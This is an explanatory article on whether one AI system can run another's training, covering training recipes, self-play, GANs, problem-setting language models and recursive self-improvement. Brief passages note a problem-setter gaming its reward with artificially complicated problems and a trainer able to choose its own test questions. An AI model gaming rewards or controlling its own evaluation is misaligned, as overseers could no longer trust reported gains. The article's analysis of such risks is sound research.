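# Whether one AI system can supervise and redesign the training of another

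## The decisions that go into training a model

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer finds a program's settings from examples. The result is a model, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer changes the parameters step by step until the model does some task well. People have usually decided the rest, including which examples to use, what form the model takes, how to score its mistakes and when to stop. Search programs have made some of these choices for years, and language models can now write the code for a training run, start it and read the results. Whether one AI system can take charge of another's training has therefore become a practical question. Here, the trainer is the AI system that makes decisions about another model's training, and the learner is the model whose parameters change.

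Suppose a person has 10,000 photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and wants a program that can tell the two animals apart in new photographs.

### One step of training

The learner takes in the colour values of a photograph's pixels and returns a probability for each label. In their textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), François Chollet and Matthew Watson build a small network for this job with 1,569,089 parameters. The parameters start at random values, so the first answers are worthless. Improving the answers requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong they are. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the correct label. The loss on a photograph is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%.

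Chollet and Watson explain the next move with a single parameter. Its value is 0.3 and the loss is 0.5. At 0.35 the loss would be 0.6, and at 0.25 it would be 0.4. The slope is therefore 2 (the loss rises by 0.1 when the parameter rises by 0.05), and the parameter should go down. Testing 1.5 million parameters one at a time like this would be hopelessly slow, but calculus gives all the slopes in one pass. The list of slopes is the gradient, written ∇L, and a gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its own slope:

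```
θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)
```

θ stands for all the parameters before the step and θ′ for the same parameters after it. η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter in the example moves from 0.3 to 0.28, and the loss should fall to about 0.46. The computer then draws another small batch of photographs and does the same again, thousands of times over. This is the inner loop: the ordinary training process that adjusts the learner's parameters.

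### What a person decides beforehand

The inner loop runs without attention once it has started, but somebody has to set it up. In the cats and dogs example, that means choosing the data, how to split it, the architecture, the augmentation, the learning rule and the budget.

The data come first. A sensible person would look through a few hundred of the photographs, correct wrong labels, delete duplicates and check that cats and dogs appear in similar numbers. Chollet and Watson advise that putting money and effort into the data almost always brings a greater return than putting them into a better model. Intuition about what counts as good data can also mislead. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, made its language model SmolLM3. It warns that training on scientific papers can make a small language model worse, even though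 they are full of knowledge, because their style is so narrow and specialised.

Next the person splits the photographs, perhaps putting 7,000 into a training set, 1,000 into a development set and 2,000 into a held-out set. Only the training set is used to change the learner's parameters. The person may use scores on the development set to choose between arrangements. Scores on the held-out set must not influence any decision, because a test used to make choices gradually stops measuring performance on new photographs. A careless split can also ruin the measurement. If the files are sorted with cats first and the person splits them without shuffling, the held-out set at the end will contain only dogs. If the same photograph is in both the training set and the held-out set, the learner has already seen the answer. This is an example of contamination, the presence of test questions or their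 answers in the training data.

The architecture is the pattern of calculations that turns pixels into probabilities. For photographs, the person would probably pick a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture so that it can detect an ear wherever it appears. The person must also choose the number of layers, the number of filters in each, and whether the parameters start at random values or at values that somebody else has already trained on other pictures.

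Augmentation means altering the training examples to get more variety from the same source. Here the person would flip photographs left to right, rotate them slightly and zoom in or out. Choosing these alterations requires knowledge of the subject, because a mirrored cat is still a cat, but a mirrored letter may be a different letter or not a letter at all.

The learning rule consists of the objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and the update formula. The person cares about the share of photographs that the learner gets wrong, but that share changes in jumps as individual photographs switch between right and wrong, so it provides no useful gradient. The person would therefore use cross-entropy, which changes smoothly, as the objective. For the update, the person would use Adam, a popular variant of the gradient step that also uses earlier gradients, and try a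 few learning rates. A bad learning rate can ruin training even when the other choices are good. When Chollet and Watson trained a recogniser of handwritten digits with a learning rate of 1, its accuracy got stuck between 20% and 40%, but the same network trained normally at 0.01.

The last decisions are the budget, say 100 passes through the training photographs, and the rule for stopping. The common rule is to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that point) whenever the development loss reaches a new low, and to keep the last one saved. In Chollet and Watson's first cat-and-dog run, the development loss was lowest after about ten passes. The training loss kept falling after that, but only because the network was memorising its examples.

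A full set of such decisions, specific enough to run, is called a recipe. Chollet and Watson's results illustrate how much the recipe can affect accuracy. They had 2,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, and their first recipe reached 78.6% accuracy on test photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Adding augmentation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised this to 83.9%. Starting from a larger network already trained on 1.4 million other pictures raised it to 98.6%. They note that the last comparison is not quite fair because those other pictures included many cats and dogs, so the choice of starting point was partly a choice of data.

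### The outer loop

After seeing how a learner turned out, the person changes the recipe and trains again. This second process is the outer loop. Mathematicians call the arrangement a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. With r for the recipe:

```
choose r to minimise     L_held-out( θ*(r) )
where θ*(r) minimises    L_train( θ, r )   over θ
```

The lower line is the inner loop, which takes the recipe as given and finds the parameters θ*(r) with the lowest training loss. The upper line compares recipes by how well the resulting learners do on photographs not used in their training. The upper line cannot be used literally as a search procedure, because using the held-out scores to guide the search would turn the held-out set into a second development set. In practice, people minimise the development loss and measure the held-out loss once, at the end.

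*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for automating the search, uses the same structure and explains why the two lines cannot be merged. If the computer chose the recipe by training loss as well, it would switch off augmentation and pick an enormous network, since both make 7,000 photographs easier to memorise. In the survey's example, a penalty meant to keep a model simple drops to the smallest value allowed, whatever the data. The searches it describes usually keep the dataset fixed and vary only settings known as hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, while a recipe also includes the data.

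The outer problem is far harder than the inner one, first because scoring a single recipe takes a whole training run. Three architectures, three sets of augmentations, four learning rates and two starting points make 72 combinations. At two hours a run, that is six days of computing for one small classifier. Language models take far more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training and evaluating the model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Most of that went on running a recipe the institute had already chosen.

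Finding a good training recipe takes computing time beyond the main training run. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran more than 100 trials. Trials and debugging together took 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Across a whole company, final runs can account for a smaller share of computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% of the budgets of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the year after. The rest of each budget covers synthetic data and models that the companies never released, as well as the search for better recipes, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

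Full-size training runs of a large model are too expensive to repeat for every idea, so developers test their ideas on small models first. Hugging Face ran many of its trials on a model with 1 billion parameters, and each took a day and a half on eight processors. It found that it could confidently rule out changes that made the small model worse, but changes that improved the small model might not help in the full run.

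Noise also makes it hard to tell which recipe is better. Two runs of the same recipe start from different random values and produce different models; Chollet and Watson tell readers who repeat their first experiment to expect a result within a few percentage points of theirs. The test adds more noise. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, its score on 1,000 development photographs has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a recipe that leads by one point may be no better. The problem is severe for small trial language models. Ettinger and colleagues found that on some tasks such models can score no better than chance, and that the differences between them are hard to tell from noise. In response, they pooled related tasks, added questions to the noisy ones and dropped some tasks.

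The third difficulty is that the outer problem usually has no gradient. A network can have five layers or six but nothing in between, so there is no slope to follow. Some choices also exist only if others have gone a certain way. For example, the width of the sixth layer is a setting only in networks with at least six layers. When a setting varies smoothly, like the strength of a penalty, it is possible to differentiate through the training process itself, as *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) does. The resulting gradients are approximate, however. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that inner training rarely reaches the exact minimum that the formula assumes, and that the quality of the outer gradient depends on details such as when training stops.

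That leaves trial and error, and programs have long done part of it. Bayesian optimisation, an established method, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo this way, and according to Franceschi and colleagues the program's win rate in games against itself rose from 50% to 66.5%. People still chose which settings to search, and that choice matters a good deal. Franceschi and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The researchers let the search choose how to turn text into numbers, which others had fixed in advance, and a very simple model then reached 91.56% accuracy, nearly matching a neural network's 91.58%.

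### Language models as learners and as trainers

The learners in recent work are mostly language models, which developers train in stages. The early stages produce a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then ran two shorter stages on more selected text. A base model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant.

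Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the desired output, such as questions with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score, or reward, can depend only on whether the final number is right. Between these two stages, many developers add preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better.

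Developers also choose the order of the training stages. Of the models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through preference optimisation before reinforcement learning, Apertus 1.5 went through them in the reverse order, and one version of Olmo 3 went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. Some useful choices are hard to guess. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo team gave its plain conversational model the fine-tuning meant for its step-by-step reasoning model, because this improved mathematics and code without making the answers longer. Post-training is also the most practical part of training to repeat. It took about 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days, and the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

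An agent is a language model that works through tools, for example by writing code, running it and reading the results, so it is a natural candidate for the outer loop. Hugging Face keeps the recipe for its trial model in a text file that sets the data mixture (70% educational web pages, 20% Python code, 10% mathematics), the number of layers, the learning rate and the number of steps. An agent can edit such a file, launch the run and read the scores.

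For the learner, all of this is part of the frame, which is everything that is set before training starts and that training does not change. Self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, produces new experience but does not change the frame. A trainer in the full sense would have to decide what goes into the frame. But a trainer free to choose the data could also choose the questions used to test whether the learner has improved, unless somebody prevents it. We therefore need to find out which of these decisions an AI can make for another model, and who judges the result.

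## What self-play and GANs automate, and what they leave fixed

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman standard at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Nobody gave it games to study or told it which positions were good. AlphaZero trained itself in the sense that it produced all of its own training examples, but people made nearly every other decision about how it was trained. The same division holds for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks compete, and, with some complications, for newer systems in which language models set their own problems.

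### AlphaZero step by step

AlphaZero has one neural network, which starts with random parameters. The network takes a board position and returns a list of move probabilities, p, and a number, v, that predicts the result of the game. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program uses these outputs to guide a tree search before every move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, where the network supplies a new p and v. Along the way, the search favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, moves that have led to good values, and moves that it has seldom tried. After 800 simulations, the program calculates the share that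 tried each move from the current position. These shares, written π, are usually a better guide than p because they reflect what happens several moves later.

The program picks a move in proportion to π, then does the same for the other side, and so on to the end of the game. The rules then give the result, z. Every position in the game has now become a training example with two targets: π for the move probabilities and z for the prediction. Training reduces this loss:

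```
l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²
```

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's. The third penalises large parameters to discourage memorising, and c sets its strength. Suppose the player to move went on to win (z = 1), but the network had predicted v = 0.2 and given two moves 50% each, while the search divided its visits between them 70 to 30. The first term is then 0.64 and the second 0.69. A gradient step moves v towards 1 and p towards 70/30, where the second term reaches its minimum of 0.61. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better targets.

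DeepMind trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the network. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion chess program, after about four hours. The fully trained version played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72.

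Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into AlphaZero. It had the exact rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. For chess, the researchers encoded the board as 119 grids that hold the pieces over the last eight positions, castling rights, repetitions and move counts, and they encoded the moves as 4,672 possibilities. They also chose a network suited to grids, the 800 simulations, the maximum game length, the amount of random noise that makes the program explore, and the learning rate, which started at 0.2 and fell tenfold at three points. Nothing that happened in 44 million games could alter any of this. If the rules had mistakenly counted stalemate as a win, AlphaZero would have learned to force stalemate.

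People changed the training recipe between one program and the next. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go, trained on eight rotated and mirrored copies of each position. A new network took over its self-play games only after beating the previous best by a margin of 55%. Silver and colleagues dropped both practices. They had to drop the copies because pawns move in only one direction, so a rotated chess position is a different position. Recognizing this required knowledge of chess, and self-play had no way to change the recipe in response.

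### The outer loop that tuned AlphaGo

DeepMind used a separate program to automate the choice of some settings. The version of AlphaGo that played the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 combined neural networks with a search that had many adjustable settings. In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) first tested values for one setting at a time. Each value took 1,000 games, or 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days.

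They switched to Bayesian optimisation and tuned between three and ten settings together. The tuning program tried each combination in 50 games against a fixed baseline version of AlphaGo, then moved on to the one with the largest expected improvement. A win rate measured over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but the program's statistical model allowed for this noise and combined the results of all the trials. In two rounds of development before the match, tuning the search raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. The 66.5% that Franceschi and colleagues quote is the win rate using a formula that divides thinking time between moves, measured against a flat 30 seconds per move. Many of the best values were far from those that people had picked by hand. Some depended on one another so strongly that tuning the settings one or two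 at a time would not have found them.

This outer loop mostly tuned how finished networks played, not how they learned. Chen and colleagues explain that they already had reliable ways of tuning the networks. The exception was a set of fast players that generated games for training, so tuning them improved the data for the next networks. These players spent as little as a quarter of a second on a move, and tuning raised their playing strength by 129 to 300 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 68% to 85% of games against the untuned version.

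AlphaGo judged positions partly with a network and partly by playing games out quickly to the end. The tuning program could change the weight given to each method but could not redesign the player to work without one. The team eventually made that change itself, abandoning the fast playouts as the tuning kept shifting weight towards the network. DeepMind later tuned AlphaGo Zero's search in the same way, and AlphaZero reused the values for all three of its games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, lists some of AlphaGo Zero's settings, including 25,000 self-play games per iteration and 1,600 simulations per move. It recommends leaving such settings to machine optimisation because their effects can interfere with one another.

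### Two networks in competition

A GAN replaces the game result with the judgement of a second network. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method for producing new examples that resemble a given collection, such as photographs of faces. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator, D, receives a picture x and returns the probability that it came from the collection and not from the generator. They train on one formula in opposite directions:

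```
min over G, max over D:   V = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]
```

E stands for an average, over real pictures in the first term and generated ones in the second. If the discriminator gives one real picture 0.80 and one fake 0.30, then V = log 0.80 + log 0.70 = −0.58. A discriminator step might move these to 0.85 and 0.25, which raises V to −0.45. A generator step then changes the fake so that the discriminator gives it 0.40, and V falls to −0.67. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one step of each. They proved that the ideal end point is a generator whose pictures have the same distribution as the collection. The best discriminator then gives every picture 0.5, and V is −log 4, or about −1.39.

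The first version of this method had a flaw that people had to fix. An untrained generator makes such poor pictures that the discriminator may give them a score of 0.01. At that score, log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat, so the generator has little to learn from. The researchers fixed this by having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but is about a hundred times as steep at that score.

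The competition can also fail through what is now called mode collapse. If the generator is trained for too many steps without updating the discriminator, it can turn many different random inputs into the same picture, perhaps one face that the discriminator rates highly. Each fake may look convincing, but the collection has lost its variety. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the two networks must therefore stay well synchronised, so the developer also had to choose how many discriminator steps to run for each generator step.

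Goodfellow and colleagues also chose the image collections (handwritten digits, faces and small colour photographs), the form of both networks, and the use of dropout in the discriminator. They could not measure success by the discriminator's output, because a weak discriminator also returns 0.5. Instead, they estimated how probable real test images were under the generator's distribution. The GAN outscored the best older method in their comparison on digits, 225 to 214, but scored below the best one on faces, 2,057 to 2,110. They noted that the estimate was noisy and worked poorly for data as complex as images.

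GANs look rather like the bilevel problem of choosing a recipe. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to the method, even describes the solution as a minimisation in an outer loop around a maximisation in an inner one. But both of those loops adjust parameters. Writing φ for the parameters of the opponent or discriminator and r for the recipe, the difference is:

```
competition:   θ′ = θ − η ∇θ L(θ, φ; r)     φ′ = a similar step under the same r     r′ = r
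outer loop:    r′ = a new recipe, chosen after seeing how the learner turned out
```

Changing φ changes the learner's experience or its loss. An updated discriminator gives the generator a new gradient, and a stronger opponent leads AlphaZero into positions it would not otherwise have met (AlphaZero's opponent is the same network as the learner, so φ and θ are identical). Neither the discriminator nor the opponent can introduce a new image dataset, add a layer to a network or replace winning as the objective.

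### Learning the rules and building the mazes

Some later systems move the line between what training changes and what people fix. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches without the rules. In Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the network turns the board into a hidden state, which is just a list of numbers. A second part of the network takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A third gives the familiar p and v. Training unrolls five imagined moves and compares the predictions at each step with what happened in the real game and what the search recommended:

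```
l = Σ (reward error + value error + move error) + c‖θ‖²     summed over steps k = 0 … 5
```

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the next position, rule out illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search did all three without being given the rules. MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, with a smaller network. It also beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari video games, none of which AlphaZero could have played.

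So MuZero learned from its observations how a game works, which had previously been part of the fixed setup. Outside the search, the real game still supplied the legal moves in the current position, the next board and the final result. MuZero also could not lengthen its own input. Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the chess input from the last 8 positions to the last 100, because the network otherwise lacked the information to predict draws correctly.

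PAIRED comes closer to one AI arranging another's training, since it has a separate network that builds the learner's practice environments. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, tested it mainly on finding a way through mazes. The network that builds them, the adversary, chooses where to put the learner, the goal and each block. Training the adversary simply to make the learner fail would be useless, because it could wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore adds a second maze-solver, the antagonist, and trains the adversary to maximise regret:

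```
regret(maze) = U(antagonist) − U(learner)
```

U is the reward each solver collects. An impossible maze gives both solvers 0, so the regret is 0, and an easy maze gives little regret because both solve it. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the learner 0.2, the regret is 0.7. Faster solutions earn more reward, so the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the learner cannot. As the learner improves, the adversary has to make the mazes harder.

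Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on mazes that a person had designed. On the two hardest, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Learners trained against an adversary that simply minimised their reward succeeded in 10% and 0%, and learners trained on random layouts failed every time. The success rates are low, but the comparison shows that learning which environments to present can prepare a learner for tests that random layouts do not.

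PAIRED's adversary controlled only the layout. Developers designed the world as a grid with blocks and a goal, and decided how far the learner could see and what earned reward. Dennis and colleagues also chose the training settings for these tests by comparing results on a set of validation mazes. PAIRED thus automated the choice of environments, but people still ran the outer loop.

### Language models that set their own problems

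A language model can write almost any problem, so it has far more choices than a designer of mazes. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As solver, it sees two of the three and has to supply the third: the output, an input that would produce the given output, or a program that fits several examples. The computer checks the answer by running code, so nobody has to write an answer key.

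The proposer's reward depends on the share s of attempts at a problem that the solver gets right:

```
reward = 0        if s = 0 or s = 1
reward = 1 − s    otherwise
```

The reward is 0.75 for a problem the solver gets right a quarter of the time and 0.1 for one it gets right nine times in ten. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems the solver almost never gets right.

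The method started from a single trivial program that returns its input, and raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 human-curated examples, scored 48.6. The 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On problems like those used in training, the 3-billion-parameter version seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

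"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. The learner started as a model already trained on text and code, and its improvement depended a lot on which model that was. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from a recipe that used curated mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues also fixed the three kinds of task, the prompts, both reward formulas and the update rule. They accepted a program only if it ran without error, avoided certain software packages and gave the same output twice.

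*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does without the computer's check and trains two copies of a language model in turn. One copy, the Challenger, earns reward for problems at the edge of what the other, the Solver, can do. The Solver answers each problem several times, its most common answer becomes the label, and training then rewards it for agreeing with that label. The *R-Zero* project page lists overall averages for a 4-billion-parameter model of 27.10 before training and 34.27, 34.92 and 34.64 after each of three rounds. Nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the average fell slightly in the third, although the mathematics score still rose slightly. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by only 0.28 points in the third round.

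Meanwhile, the labels' accuracy, measured against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Harder problems make the Solver's most common answer less reliable, and training on a wrong majority answer makes the model more confident in its mistake. R-Zero automates the feedback more fully than Absolute Zero does, which makes that feedback less reliable.

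People also set the training schedule of such systems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, trains the challenger for 5 steps and then the solver for 10, with a fixed learning rate and a reward of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time it gets a new set of problems.

### Where this kind of self-play levels off

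A model that sets its own problems tends to stop improving, though in principle it could go on forever, and studies from 2026 offer several explanations. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the plateau to the problem-setter, which over a long run learns to collect reward with artificially complicated problems that teach the solver little. *R-Diverse* (2026) points to repetition that ordinary checks miss. A batch of problems may look varied even though the same problems return in later batches, or differently worded problems call for the same reasoning. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once the model has learned what it can from the information in the training signal, more training amounts to copying its own outputs.

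Self-play that imitates given examples also has a limit. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model improved at first but levelled off after the third of six rounds. The paper's theory treats such self-play as imitation, which cannot improve indefinitely. These explanations concern different systems, and more than one could apply to the same run.

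In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separately tested two possible causes of failure: the gate that decides which proposed problems enter training, and the reward for solving them. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, including one that measured only whether the solver agreed with itself. Without the gate, none of the rewards prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up collapse, because clean problems helped the solver reach consistent but wrong answers sooner. The Python checks in Absolute Zero are a gate of this kind, written by people.

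Most of these findings lead to a change in the frame. Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, in which the same model scores how natural each new problem is and how relevant it is to a set of unsolved target problems. They tested the method on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In under 80 rounds, it passed the level at which their best ordinary reinforcement learning was heading for a plateau. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. A plateau in one recipe therefore doesn't prove a general limit. But researchers diagnosed the plateau and rewrote the recipe, which the self-play loop had no way to do.

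### Choosing tasks as a way of choosing data

One could object that this draws the line in the wrong place, since the data are among the most important parts of a recipe and a system that writes every training problem has surely chosen the data. R-Zero's results support the objection. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.83 when an untrained Challenger set the problems and 34.27 after one round with a trained Challenger, so choosing better problems accounted for nearly half of the first round's gain.

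The objection is right that AlphaZero, PAIRED, Absolute Zero and R-Zero automate a decision about data that people used to make, because they choose individual examples in response to what the learner can do. But they do not choose the source of those examples. For example, Absolute Zero can write a new program but cannot determine that its learner would gain more from scientific papers and then collect them. The objection is weaker for GANs, because the real pictures never change.

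The distinction is less sharp for language models than for games. Python can express a huge range of tasks, so a proposer that writes programs has far more freedom than an adversary that places blocks, but it still follows a preference for certain problems that people wrote into its reward. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) keeps its problem generator fixed instead of training a challenger. A fixed procedure uses the solver's current state to set the target for the next round's problems and to label them. If a fixed procedure can choose problems in the challenger's place, then choosing them does not require judging the training recipe as a whole.

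*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, similarly distinguishes the model, its environment (which includes the tasks), the feedback, and the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. It classes Absolute Zero and R-Zero as ways of training the model, and notes that a system can keep producing better models while its method of improvement stays fixed.

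The table sets out which decisions each method automates.

| Method | Individual training examples | Feedback during training | Source of data | Networks and learning rule | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Automated: positions from its own games | Partly: search gives move targets, rules give the result | People: the rules of the game | People | People: matches against other programs |
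| Bayesian tuning of AlphaGo | Partly: stronger players for generating games | People | People | People; the program tunes 3–10 playing settings | People: win rate against a fixed version |
| GAN | Partly: fakes automated, real examples given | Automated: the discriminator's judgement | People: a collection of pictures | People | People: probability of real test pictures |
| MuZero | Automated: its own games | Partly: search gives move targets, the game gives rewards | People: the real game | People; the network learns a model of the game | People: game scores and matches |
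| PAIRED | Automated: maze layouts | Partly: regret from a second solver, reward rules given | People: a grid with blocks and a goal | People | People: hand-designed mazes |
| Absolute Zero | Automated: programs and inputs | Partly: running code checks answers, reward formulas given | People: a base model and three kinds of task | People | People: public benchmarks |
| R-Zero | Automated: problems | Mostly: majority vote gives labels, reward formulas given | People: a base model and the focus on mathematics | People | People: public benchmarks |

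## What would count as one AI running another's training

AlphaZero, GANs and language models that set their own problems all work inside a recipe that people wrote. A system that rewrites the recipe does more, but researchers have not agreed on how much an AI must decide before it counts as running another model's training. Several groups have published criteria for neighbouring questions, and together these suggest five tests:

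1. A trainer distinct from the learner changes the learner by changing its recipe.
2. The trainer can alter several decisions in the recipe, and can do so in open form, such as by writing code, instead of picking from a menu.
3. The trainer's choices respond to evidence from earlier runs, so the gain does not come merely from trying many recipes and keeping the best.
4. The learner's gain holds on a test that the trainer did not control.
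5. Whoever describes the system states who set the goal.

A system can fail any of these except the last, which is a demand on the people who report the result.

### A model that learned to teach

In *Learning to Teach*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018) gave a formal definition of a trainer. They treated ordinary training as a function, μ, that takes three inputs and returns the learner's parameters:

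```
ordinary training:    θ* = μ(D, L, Ω) = the θ in Ω with the lowest total loss L on D
the trainer's task:   choose D, L and Ω to minimise the error of μ(D, L, Ω) on test data
```

D is the training data and L is the loss. Ω is the hypothesis space, the set of models the learner could become, so choosing Ω is roughly choosing the architecture. This is the same bilevel problem, except that the recipe is split into three parts and a model replaces the person.

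The experiment was much narrower than the definition. Training examples arrived in random batches, and the trainer, a three-layer network, kept or dropped each one. Its inputs included the number of batches so far, the learner's recent accuracy and the learner's loss on the example. Over repeated training runs, the trainer learned by reinforcement learning from this reward:

```
reward = −log( t / T )
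```

Here t is the number of batches the learner needed to reach a chosen accuracy on a development set, and T is the maximum allowed. Reaching that accuracy in half the allowed batches earns 0.69, and reaching it in a quarter of them earns 1.39.

Fan and colleagues trained the trainer on one half of the data, froze it, and had it teach a new learner on the other half. On a separate test set of handwritten digits, the learner reached 96% accuracy with about 45% of the examples that an untaught learner needed. On small colour photographs, it needed about half. The trainer also did better than a control that dropped the same share of examples at random in each pass, so it mattered which examples were dropped. Its choices varied with the subject. It increasingly dropped easy images, but it started the learner on easy film reviews. When the researchers rewarded accuracy instead of speed, the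 learner classified 89.46% of film reviews correctly, compared with 88.54% without a trainer.

This trainer was a separate model, it learned from earlier runs, and its learners improved on a test withheld from the trainer. But it made only a yes-or-no decision for each example. Later work, starting with *Learning to Teach with Dynamic Loss Functions* (2018), has extended the method to the loss. According to *L2T-DLN* (2023), research in this line has mainly dealt with losses and data, leaving the choice of hypothesis space largely unexplored.

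### Where the trainer ends and the learner begins

Most newer frameworks are about systems that improve themselves, so they don't require a separate learner. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, set four criteria for what they call recursive self-design. It requires a target system that can be inspected and changed, an AI-driven process that proposes changes to it, feedback that influences which changes survive, and further rounds that start from the surviving versions.

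Their clearest example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and working methods. Over 80 rounds, it went from solving 20% of a set of real programming problems to 50%. The language model inside it stayed the same, so the agent improved without any training. Conversely, an AI that turned a base model into an excellent assistant and then stopped would have run another model's training but would fail the criterion of continuation. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) uses a similar criterion, including in its census only systems that modify their own data, weights or surrounding software and then carry the modified version into the next round.

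Whether a system changes itself or something else depends on where one draws its boundary. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes three systems: a model, the model together with its optimiser, and a whole automated training pipeline. A trainer and learner modify themselves if the boundary encloses both, but if it encloses only the learner, the change comes from outside. Koch argues that widening the boundary changes which system is being discussed but doesn't make the original model a self-modifier, so the boundary must stay the same across examples. For one AI to count as training another, the boundary has to run between them. It can separate R-Zero's two copies of a language model, but Absolute Zero uses a single set of parameters for both roles and so has no distinct trainer.

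The survey by Liu and colleagues helps to decide what belongs on the trainer's side. They write one round of improvement as:

```
X′ = I( X ; Φ )
```

X is the thing being changed, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver. The improver both proposes and selects changes, so if an agent proposes recipes and a person reads the results and picks one, the agent is only part of the improver. Liu and colleagues also note that in benchmarks of model training, the model being trained may differ from the model that runs the agent.

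### Menus and code

Fan and colleagues' three inputs are a precedent for requiring several decisions. *AI-GAs* (2019) proposes algorithms that would themselves produce general AI. It similarly lists architectures, learning algorithms and learning environments, and recommends working on all three and combining them.

Open form matters because a menu limits the trainer to what somebody has already thought of. A search over 72 combinations of architecture, augmentation, learning rate and starting point can find the best of the 72, but it cannot reveal that a tenth of the dog photographs are mislabelled, because no option involves relabelling. An agent that writes code can look at the learner's mistakes and correct the labels. Similarly, Li and colleagues would regard a change to the number of retries as weak evidence of self-design and a new editing tool as stronger evidence.

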